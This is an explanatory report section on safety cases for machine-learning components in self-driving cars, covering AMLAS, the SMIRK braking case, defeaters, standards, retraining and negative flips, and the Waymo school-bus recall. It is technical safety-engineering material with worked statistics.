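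5. **Verification.** Independent testers use pictures the developers have never seen, with extra weight on difficult cases. They add proofs where the tools can manage them, for instance to find how much artificial fog the network tolerates.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the car and test again. The car's computer may store the weights less precisely than the development machine did, which can change the results. They also plan how to detect broken assumptions during operation.

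At each stage, engineers write part of the argument by filling in a reusable template. If a stage gives a bad result, they return to an earlier one.

The method identifies which steps need a justification but does not supply one. The step from the first stage to the second shows why a justification is needed. A network that detected only 90% of signs, with no false detections, could score 0.90 and still miss the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask engineers to show that their threshold satisfies the original requirements, and they say that how to choose precise metrics is still an open question. The figure for false detections also puts a heavy burden on the rest of the car, because at ten frames a second, 1% of frames means an average of one frame with a false stop sign every ten seconds.

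### SMIRK, a safety case anyone can read

Sivakumar and colleagues complain that researchers who propose methods for learned components often don't publish a complete safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, following AMLAS, and also released the software and data.

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects pictures that differ too much from the training data. The car brakes only if the first network detects a pedestrian and the second does not reject the picture.

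The team kept the operational domain as simple as it could: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Even so, the safety case required 34 documents and other items of evidence.

The simulator offered eight human figures, and the team ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. Three figures went into the development data and two into the internal tests. The other three, a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, were for verification, which engineers from a company that had not developed the network carried out. They also tested the system on simple shapes such as cubes and pyramids, for which it should not brake. The results on the verification pictures were:

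| Requirement | Limit | First network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The anomaly detector brought false detections below the limit, but it raised the number of misses within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. Across all distances, 92% of the additional misses were of the road worker. The first network missed him in 54 pictures and the combined system in 2,600. None of the three figures in the training data was a road worker, which probably explains why the detector treated him as an anomaly.

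The misses also cluster. If they were independent, fewer than 0.4% of five-picture sequences would contain two or more misses, but the measured share is about six times that. SMIRK's design makes the clustering worse, because the system ignores an object once the detector has rejected it.

Borg and colleagues accepted more misses in return for fewer false detections because SMIRK assists a human driver. The driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can't counteract needless emergency braking. A driverless car would have no driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian.

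In the last row of the table, the written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the limit used in the results is 3%. The paper concludes that the component meets every requirement, but the measured rate is 2.3%, so the component fails this one as written.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample, they would show only that the system fails to brake in fewer than about 11% of emergencies.

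Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and that simulated data is an especially poor source of non-pedestrian examples. They had to switch off the anomaly detector within 10 m because its results there were highly unreliable. Another weakness is that the team took the 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it was achievable, but did not derive it from a tolerable rate of harm.

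### Where an argument can be weak

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, look for weaknesses in three places: the context of a claim, the evidence for it, and the inference from one to the other. They apply this to a pedestrian recognition network with a detector for unfamiliar inputs:

- **Context.** To define an unfamiliar picture, engineers first have to define a familiar one, but they have no complete description of pedestrians to start from.
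- **Evidence.** Unfamiliar inputs are rare and hard to define, so tests on a chosen set of them reveal little about how well the detector will work on the road.
- **Inference.** Even a perfect detector reduces failures only if unfamiliar inputs cause them.

SMIRK shows why the inference matters. The first network recognised the road worker almost every time, even though he was unfamiliar. The anomaly detector worked as its designers intended, but it made the system worse at detecting him.

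Burton and Herd also distinguish doubts that can be measured statistically from those that can't. Engineers can't use a statistical bound on the failure rate to determine whether the tested emergencies resemble the ones in the next city, or whether they have understood what causes failures. Those questions need arguments in words, and a very narrow confidence interval may distract engineers from them.

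The remedies Burton and Herd propose mostly make the problem smaller. Engineers can require a self-driving car to detect any obstacle, human or not, which avoids the need to define a pedestrian. They can also restrict where the car drives and relax the restrictions as operating evidence accumulates. Burton and Herd expect a convincing safety case to be possible where engineers understand either the environment and task or the system's behaviour very well. Where engineers understand neither, Burton and Herd consider such a case inconceivable with current methods. Waymo's driving record has since provided strong statistical evidence about injuries on city streets, but no developer has such a record before a first release.

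### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the support for it. Suppose the safety case for the braking example claims that the camera and lidar never miss the same pedestrian, and cites 10,000 test runs. A recording in which both miss someone lying in heavy spray is a rebutting defeater, because it shows that the claim is false. If none of the test runs included spray, that is an undercutting defeater, because the claim might still be true but the tests do not support it in those conditions.

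The search for defeaters is central to the framework that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby describe in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Developers look for defeaters, sometimes by building a counter-case that the system is unsafe, and record each one with their response, which might be to change the design, gather more evidence or narrow the claim. They must also make the reasoning deductive wherever possible, so that the lower claims, if true, guarantee the one above. This moves most of the doubt to the evidence and the stated assumptions, where reviewers can see it.

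Some defeaters will remain. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that the framework treats these as a separate, residual part of the case, which someone has to accept explicitly. In the braking example, the manufacturer might accept that the car could fail to detect a person lying in spray, state its estimate of how often this happens, and record who made the decision. The method does not help with defeaters that nobody thinks of, so the people searching for defeaters should include some who did not design the system.

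### Putting a number on confidence

A single figure, such as 97% confidence in the main claim, would be a convenient summary of all this, and several methods produce one or something like it. The simplest counts defeaters. If a team has resolved eight out of ten, its "Baconian probability" is 8|10. The notation looks like a fraction, but nothing defines how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and one of the two unresolved defeaters may concern a fault that kills someone.

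Other methods assign a probability or degree of belief to each piece of evidence, then combine these values to work out how much confidence the argument's main claim deserves. They often use a Bayesian network (a diagram of which statements depend on which) or Dempster-Shafer theory. Burton and Herd object that all these methods need reliable numbers for the individual parts of the argument, and that those numbers are uncertain and subjective.

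Dependence between pieces of evidence causes another problem. Suppose engineers test an unsafe pedestrian-recognition network on simulated pictures and in simulated drives, using the same simulator for both. There is a 5% chance that the simulator makes pedestrians too easy to recognise, in which case the network passes both tests. If the simulator is realistic, each test independently has a 5% chance of passing the network.

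- Chance of passing one test: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%
- Chance of passing both, if they were independent: 0.0975² = 0.95%
- Actual chance of passing both: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 5.2%

Multiplying the probabilities makes the evidence look more than five times as strong as it is. Further tests in the same simulator can never bring the chance that an unsafe network passes them all below 5%. A track test with real dummies does not depend on the simulator, so even if an unsafe network would pass it 10% of the time, the chance of that network passing both it and one simulator test would be about 1%. All of SMIRK's evidence about performance shares an assumption of this kind.

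Small doubts about the argument also matter a great deal when the target is very low. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the case for one failure in a million emergencies is sound, and thinks that if it is not, the true rate could be one in a thousand. The expected failure rate is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

which is eleven times the budget, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

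Practitioners seem unconvinced by these methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named any one of Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory as a way of gaining confidence. The paper still uses Assurance 2.0's probabilities, on the grounds that they can help compare cases even if their absolute values mean little. That is sensible, because if a new lidar test raises the figure from 90% to 94% and a new simulator test hardly changes it, the team learns where to spend its money. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves hold that no single measurement can capture confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

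### What the main rules ask for

The rules for learned components overlap, and a manufacturer may have to satisfy several at once.

| Rule | What it asks | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control of hazards from faults in a car's electronics and software | Second edition 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Control of hazards from the limitations of a car that works as designed, and from foreseeable misuse | Published 2022 |
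| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, data management and an assurance argument for AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for a whole autonomous product | First edition 2020, third 2023 |
| European aviation regulator's guidance | Evidence about the data, training and testing of learned components in aviation | First guidance 2021, extended 2024, formal proposal November 2025 |
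| SAE ARP6983 | A development process for aviation products that contain machine learning | Joint working group of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed 2019 |
| UN rules on automated driving | Proof of no unreasonable risk, an audited safety management system, and reports from the road | Announced June 2026 |

ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate attacks. Neither it nor ISO 26262 was written around training data, and ISO/PAS 8800 fills that gap. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be published faster than a full ISO standard. According to Paterson and colleagues, AMLAS supported the development of ISO/PAS 8800.

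UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, lists topics that a safety case must address but sets no pass mark for driving performance. The European aviation regulator started with the easiest uses. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the regulator's first usable guidance covered only Level 1, where the learned component assists a human. The 2024 version added Level 2, where humans and AI work as a team.

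ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but UN vehicle regulations bind the countries that apply them. None of these documents specifies how low a pedestrian-detection network's miss rate must be for the network to be safe enough. The manufacturer has to propose a figure and defend it, so the safety decision depends heavily on how well the assessor can judge the argument.

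Burton and McDermid think the car standards should also require more than a low probability of unknown hazards. That probability is very uncertain in a complex system, so they want manufacturers to show that the system can cope with events nobody foresaw. They also count failures outside the software, such as when the driver's understanding of the situation differs from the car's model of it, or when a regulator approves a system without enough information.

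### A reviewer's checks

A reviewer with limited time can find many weak cases with a few checks:

- Compare the limits in the results with those in the requirements. In SMIRK, 1% became 3%.
- Trace each target back to a tolerable rate of harm. Some targets lead back to an earlier project, or to whatever the network happened to achieve.
- Wherever the argument splits a claim, ask what would fall between the parts.
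- List the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and see which ones recur. The usual ones are a simulator, a data set or a team of labellers.
- Look at results for separate groups and conditions. SMIRK's overall detection rate of 94.4% gives no hint of what happened to the road worker.
- Check that the tests used the version of the software that the manufacturer will release, on the same type of computer.
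- Read the list of unresolved doubts. A long case with an empty list probably means that nobody looked very hard.
- Ask what finding would make the developers withdraw the main claim.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Critics argue that a safety case starts from its conclusion. The people who write one set out to show that a system is safe, so they look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. They usually also work for the company that wants to sell the system.

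The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that it had missed the key dangers, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. SMIRK's changed limit is a milder example. It may be a simple slip, but authors are least likely to notice slips that favour the conclusion they want.

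These examples show that the bias can occur, but not that other approaches avoid it. A manufacturer that only has to pass a fixed list of tests can also interpret borderline results in its own favour, and the list may omit the hazard.

The main reply is that developers can counter the bias by making the search for defeaters part of their job. This seems likely to help, particularly if the searchers don't report to those who want to release the product. But a team can fill a list with easy defeaters and resolve them all. The study of 19 practitioners also suggests that few rely on Assurance 2.0 so far.

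Publication is a stronger safeguard, because it lets people with no stake in the product check the argument. Outsiders can find the discrepancy in SMIRK's limits only because Borg and colleagues published both the requirements and the results. Manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep their safety cases private, so the regulator's assessors may be the only outsiders who read them.

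## Keeping the evidence valid after updates and incidents

An assessor accepts a safety case for one version of the software and certain places, but manufacturers may replace that software every few weeks, and fleets expand into new cities. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* points out that both kinds of change affect how often a vehicle fails. Even a car with unchanged software can fall short of its target if it moves to a place where emergencies are more frequent, because to meet the target there it must fail in a smaller share of them.

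### Retraining and negative flips

When a programmer changes one function in a conventional program, engineers can trace which other functions use its result and repeat the tests that involve them. They can't isolate the effects of retraining a neural network this way, because retraining can adjust all the weights and the network uses the same weights for every picture. Training meant to improve the recognition of buses can therefore alter the result for any pedestrian.

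*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the fraction of tested cases that are negative flips. Suppose engineers run both networks on the same 10,000 pictures of pedestrians. The old network misses 100. The new one recognises 60 of those but misses 40 that the old one recognised.

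- Old miss rate: 100/10,000 = 1%
- New miss rate: (100 − 60 + 40)/10,000 = 0.8%
- Negative flip rate: 40/10,000 = 0.4%

The average has improved, yet half of the new network's misses are pedestrians the old network would have recognised. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that such flips can happen between networks with different architectures even when both learn from the same data. Engineers can't find all the flips just by checking the pictures on which the old network had low confidence, because flips can also affect cases it got right with high confidence, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). That paper's training method reduces flips among existing classes, but the network may then learn newly added classes less well.

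### Indicators tied to the safety case

To notice when evidence has gone out of date, engineers need to measure whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The braking example might have these:

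| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes achieve 5 m/s² on wet roads | Deceleration in full-force stops on wet roads | Any stop below 5 m/s² |
| The distance error is at most 2 m in 99.9% of emergencies | Early distance estimates, compared with where the pedestrian turned out to be | An error above 2 m in more than 0.1% of emergencies |
| One emergency arises per 100 hours | Emergencies per hour in each city | More than 0.01 |

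These are leading indicators, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, and UL 4600 does not allow manufacturers to rely on them alone. It also requires engineers to link each measurement to the software version it came from, because data from an old release could otherwise hide a fault in the new one.

A claim can be false even when its indicator shows no problem. The distance indicator, for example, leaves out any pedestrian the car never recognised, because there is no estimate to compare. Ratiu and colleagues add that a safety case is usually too large for engineers to attach an indicator to every claim, and that a warning may come too late to prevent harm. They suggest counting the losses that occurred without a prior warning from any lower-level indicator, which would expose gaps in the indicators, but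 only after a loss.

### From an incident to a revised safety case

When an indicator crosses its threshold or someone reports an incident, the manufacturer can proceed as follows:

1. Staff judge how much harm the event could have caused, even if it caused none, and decide whether to restrict the service at once. They might lower the speed limit, close an area to the fleet or take every car off the road.
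2. Engineers look for the cause, for instance by replacing the network's estimates with true values in a simulation and checking whether the failure disappears. They also search the fleet's records for similar events.
3. They change the software and run regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. These cover the incident, variations on it and the rest of the operational domain.
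4. They release the new version to a few cars first and watch the indicators before adding more.
5. They revise the safety case, including any other claim that relied on the same mistaken assumption, and add the indicator that would have given an earlier warning.

An error in the second step undermines the rest, because engineers who have found only one of two causes will write tests for only that one.

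### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The Waymo then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near children getting off. A media report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's investigators reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very probably done something similar before.

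The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives Waymo's explanation. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A 20 August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. The older feature caused this behaviour only after engineers changed a different part of the software.

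| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches much of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event that Waymo attributes to the fault |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events identify the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles, in stages |
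| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The Austin school district's bus cameras recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to Hoodline's *Austin schools blast Waymo after 19 robotaxis blow past buses* (2025). In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations. Austin asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses, and Waymo declined. It said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

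FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24.

The January incident differed from the pattern in the recall filing. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed it too. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but fixing how the car reasons about blocked buses would not correct a wrong answer from a person.

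In November 2026, NHTSA opened query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo reported the fix complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

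Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) explains that NHTSA has not found that the fix failed and is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. NHTSA must know of many incidents outside the public counts, because those counts alone do not put most incidents after the fix: 19 of Austin's first 24 violations came before it was complete.

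The fix may have had an effect even if most of the incidents came after it, because the later period is much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. The rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.9, even though 60% of the incidents came later. Waymo's claim of improvement and NHTSA's statement could both be true, and the remedy could still be inadequate.

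Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation does not match the videos, because in many of them the car never visibly stopped or even slowed. If so, there was at least one other cause. The November release included other changes to behaviour around school buses, so Waymo may have known of more than one weakness. Waymo's filing reports "successful validation" of the fix but does not describe the tests, so outsiders cannot judge whether they covered cars that never stopped.

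Koopman also compares Waymo's record with that of human drivers. Austin's 24 violations came from about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100 cars, while he estimates that roughly 1% of human drivers had been caught. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, since a taxi that drives all day meets more school buses than a private car does. He makes a stronger practical proposal, which is that Waymo should remove stopped school buses from its operational domain, mainly by avoiding them, until it has solved the problem. School districts publish bus stops and times, so Waymo could do much of this without relying on the car to recognise a bus.

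### What six weeks of driving can show

Koopman's broader objection is that Waymo drove most of its first 100 million miles with other versions of the software, so it is unclear how much the company could learn about any one version from those miles.

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, twice NHTSA's figure for Waymo in October 2025, and uses each release for six weeks. That is 24 million miles. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths is

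24 × 1.09/100 ≈ 0.26

Nobody can judge a single release on deaths alone, because a release as dangerous as human drivers would have a 77% chance of causing no deaths in that time, and one ten times as dangerous would still have a 7% chance. To pass RAND's test of 275 million miles without a death, the fleet would have to keep the same version for 69 weeks.

Injury crashes provide more evidence. At Waymo's past rate, about 16 would occur in 24 million miles. If engineers investigate any release with 24 or more injury crashes over that distance, they will investigate a release whose crash rate hasn't changed about 4% of the time. They will detect a doubling of the rate more than 90% of the time, but a 25% increase less than a quarter of the time.

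Adding up miles from several releases gives a larger sample but assumes that the versions are alike. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that conservative Bayesian methods can use experience with similar earlier systems. This experience can justify some starting confidence in a new release, but the August 2025 update shows that one change can introduce a fault that the earlier miles gave no reason to expect. Extending a falling trend to the next release is risky for the same reason. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* describes such forecasts as useful for planning but not for assessing safety.

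### Leading indicators and replayed events

Leading indicators give results sooner because they count events that are more common than injuries. Waymo's monitoring detected the school-bus problem without a collision. Even so, the fleet drove some 18 million miles in the about nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the completed fix.

It is hard to know how well a leading indicator predicts harm. UL 4600 recommends comparing the indicator's predictions with lagging results and adjusting the indicator accordingly. But if a release causes 0.26 deaths on average, there are almost no deaths to compare the predictions with. Engineers can check indicators against minor injuries and assume that the same relationship holds for deaths, but it may not.

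Replay tests a new version on recordings of earlier events. A simulator has to take over once the new version behaves differently from the old one. If the new version waits correctly in 300 recorded encounters with stopped school buses, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1%, provided the recordings are a fair sample. A fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a day could still illegally pass up to ten of them daily. Replay also omits anything the fleet hasn't recorded, such as a new type of bus, and it can't show how a remote employee would answer next time.

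### Arguing that a new version is no worse

A manufacturer with good evidence about the old version may only need to show that the new one is no worse. If both versions face the same emergencies, then

new failure rate = old failure rate − share fixed + share broken

The new rate can therefore exceed the old one by at most the negative flip rate, counted over whole emergencies instead of pictures. The comparison is efficient because engineers only need to examine the cases where the two versions differ.

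This argument still needs a large sample. To show that an update adds no more than 10⁻⁷ to the failure rate in the braking example, engineers would need 30 million emergencies without a negative flip. At one emergency per 100 hours, recording that many would take 3 billion hours of driving, so most would have to come from a simulator. The argument is more practical for common failures.

Small increases in the failure rate can also add up. A fleet that receives new software every six weeks gets about nine releases a year. If each release raises the failure rate by 5%, too little for a test to detect, the rate after a year is 1.05⁹ ≈ 1.55 times what it was. Engineers should therefore compare every release with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one.

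### Staged release

A staged release limits the harm an undetected fault can do. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the size of each stage depends on a conservative prediction based on the failure-free driving so far.

Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a release has no dangerous new fault. If it does have one, they don't know how often the fault causes a failure. A very frequent fault would already have shown itself, and a very rare one probably won't appear in the next stage, so the least favourable frequency lies in between. Taking that frequency gives the highest chance of a failure in the next stage:

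| Length of next stage, compared with all driving so far | Highest chance of a failure |
|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.4% |
| Equal | 2.6% |
| Ten times | 7.3% |

Slow expansion keeps the risk of each step low, but the calculation assumes that later driving resembles earlier driving. A release tried on a few cars in July would meet hardly any school buses, so its clean record would not show that it is safe around them in September. The calculation also depends on the starting figure of 90%.

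### Proving a changed network again

A proof about a network no longer applies once the weights change, but verifiers can reuse some of the work. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), an earlier tool called IVAN starts from the case splits that succeeded on a related network, and another, FANC, transfers bounds from one network to approximate versions of it.

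The tiny network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, shows how reusing splits can help. A verifier proved y ≤ 0.1 by splitting at x = 0. Suppose retraining changes the network to y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(1.02x). The verifier can try the same split first:

- If x ≥ 0, then y = x − 1.02x = −0.02x, which lies between −0.02 and 0.
- If x ≤ 0, then y = 0.

The property still holds. The verifier reused the old split instead of searching for a new one, but it recalculated both cases, so the new proof is as sound as the old one. If retraining had changed the weights a lot, the old split might have been useless and the verifier would have had to start again.

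Re-verification also has the same limits as the original proof. For example, a new proof that a network tolerates slight pixel changes would not show that the car now drives past stopped school buses.

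## Which disciplines must work together, and what each hands to the next

When machine-learning engineers retrain a network, people in several other disciplines have to check whether their own results still hold. Each group relies on figures from the others that it usually can't verify itself.

| Discipline | What its specialists supply | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | The hazards and the tolerable failure rate | That the figures they get back measure what they asked for |
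| Control theory | The error the car can tolerate and still stop | The limits on distance error and braking |
| Machine learning | A network that estimates distance | That the labels are right and the data suit the operational domain |
| Statistics | A bound on how often the network exceeds the limit | That the test emergencies are a fair sample and played no part in training |
| Formal methods | A proof that the car stops if the assumptions hold | The assumptions, including the equations for the car's motion |
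| Software engineering | The running program, its version records and its monitors | That the thresholds they receive match the assumptions of the proof |

In the braking example, the claim that the car stops for a pedestrian on a dry road passes through all six groups:

1. Safety engineers set the budget. Recognition may fail in at most 9 emergencies in 10 million, and an estimate that makes the car brake too late counts as a failure.
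2. Control engineers work out that the car can tolerate a distance error of 2 m if it brakes at the first report of 22.4 m or less.
3. Machine-learning engineers train the network to that figure.
4. Statisticians record the largest error in each of many test emergencies and calculate how often it exceeds 2 m.
5. Formal-methods specialists prove that the car stops whenever the error stays within 2 m and the brakes achieve 8 m/s².
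6. Software engineers write monitors that check whether successive distance reports are consistent and whether the road is dry, and send any violations back to the safety engineers.

The claim gets much weaker at the fourth step, because 999 recorded emergencies support a figure of only 99.9%. Somebody has to tell the safety engineers that this is about a thousand times worse than they asked for.

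### An average mistaken for a limit

The claim can also fail without anyone noticing. Training usually reduces a network's average error, so machine-learning engineers have that figure to hand. If they report the average as "an error of 2 m", the control engineers may take 2 m as the largest possible error, and the proof then depends on a limit that the network can exceed.

If the error stays the same throughout an emergency and varies between emergencies along a bell curve centred on zero, an average size of 2 m means a standard deviation of 2.5 m. The network then overestimates the distance by more than 2 m in 21% of emergencies. The car still stops in time in some of these, because a picture can arrive early enough, but it fails to do so in about 14% of all emergencies. These failures occur even though the proof contains no mistake and every group's documents give the same figure of 2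 m.

The average error would have to be about 0.33 m to meet the budget. Even that would be enough only if errors still follow the bell curve nearly five standard deviations from the centre, and checking this would require data from millions of emergencies.

"Uncertainty" causes similar trouble because its meaning varies by discipline. According to Khan and colleagues, control engineers commonly use the word for sensor noise, disturbances and inexact models. Software engineers use it for incomplete requirements and design trade-offs, and machine-learning researchers use it for training data and confidence in predictions.

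### Where practitioners see handovers fail

People who build these systems describe similar losses of meaning. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 people from five companies in seven group sessions. Every group discussed how to break down a requirement for the whole car into requirements for its parts. One participant described starting from a goal such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, then dividing it among components. Engineers could often derive a required accuracy for the system from such a goal, but they found it much harder to work out how precise the data and labels had to be. One participant said that with so many translations, "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Some clients sent an annotation company clear, precise requirements along with data that made those requirements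 impossible to meet.

Annotators can also misinterpret what a specification means. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) draws on the same interviews and a workshop with 25 people from industry. One interviewee said that hundreds of annotators had interpreted a specification differently, so the same type of object got different labels in different pictures. Workshop participants ranked inconsistent annotation as the most pressing annotation problem, and none voted for pixel precision. In the braking example, some annotators might measure the distance to a man wheeling a bicycle from the front wheel and others from the man himself. This difference could easily use up half of the 2 m allowance.

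For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in critical systems. Six said requirements did not define how varied or complete the data should be. One team had agreed to collect data under "varying weather conditions", and the interviewee asked what that meant. Monitors were also hard to specify. One interviewee's supplier would not disclose how its network worked, so when the car misbehaved, the team couldn't tell whether the fault lay in classification, planning or execution. Another interviewee pointed out that ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software.

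Testers depend on the machine-learning engineers to keep training and test data apart. If the same or very similar pictures end up in both, a fault known as data leakage, the test results are better than they should be. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker. The six who worked on data and networks treated leakage as a mistake in splitting the data, while the design and verification engineers thought more about whether the data covered enough scenarios. One design engineer did not consider leakage at all, believing it could arise only during implementation.

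A data set that covers every scenario can still leak information between training and test data. One machine-learning engineer had pooled pictures from several vehicles and put a random 70% into training. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, such a split would leave 91% of the test pictures (1 − 0.3²) with at least one training picture taken a tenth of a second before or after. The network could then score well on the test by memorising scenes. People who had encountered leakage in industry said their teams had found it long before production.

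Handovers also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers. They conclude that retraining can change what a network does before anyone updates its specification, and that teams upgrading a sensor may not update every document and calibration that depends on it. Companies also tend to adopt new architectures before they revise requirements and the hazard analysis.

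Researchers based in Gothenburg led all of these studies and drew heavily on the Swedish car industry, so agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests. None of the studies measures how often handovers fail or establishes whether a failed handover has led to a crash.

### ERATO, Assured Autonomy and Dagstuhl

Ichiro Hasuo led a project on the mathematics of systems design from October 2016 to March 2025, funded under the ERATO scheme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The project's website, ERATO MMSD, lists formal methods, software engineering, control theory, machine learning and optimisation among its fields. The team began with formal verification of systems whose inner workings are fully known. In an evaluation, JST credits the team with recognising the limits of this approach early and extending its work to systems whose governing laws are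 unclear.

JST's *HASUO Metamathematics for Systems Design* describes the resulting "top-down" use of logic. Engineers divide a safety goal into smaller assumptions that are easier to check or enforce, instead of only building up from verified facts. They combine the logic with statistical methods. The chain in the braking example has this form.

The main result for driving was goal-aware RSS, along with the logic and software for deriving its rules. JST's *Accelerating social acceptance of self-driving technology* reports that engineers can derive rules for a complex scenario in a few weeks, and says the method guarantees "ultimate safety" in such scenarios. This claim is too strong, because the rules take the positions of other vehicles as given. According to the MTSS Center at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, where Hasuo works, the research also led to a company, Imiron, founded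 through a follow-on commercialisation grant.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to develop assurance that continues while a system with learned components operates. One of its test cases was TaxiNet, the Boeing taxiing system that researchers studied using both falsification and probabilistic analysis. A shared case like this lets specialists compare their methods directly.

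The Dagstuhl seminar of April 2024 brought together researchers and engineers from aviation, the car industry, machine learning and safety engineering for a week. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, compiled by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarizes the discussions and lists open problems. Participants agreed that safety is a property of the whole system, so a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction in terms. They wanted engineers to attach performance metrics to specific requirements instead, but had no systematic method for relating those metrics to the safety of the vehicle.

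They also noted that engineers know how hardware wears out and how logical mistakes get into code, which tells them what to control and test, but have no comparable theory of how learned components fail. The participants thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible, and favoured proofs about planners and monitors. Verifiers have since handled some large networks, but only for narrow properties, so focusing proofs on planners and monitors is still good advice for pedestrian recognition.

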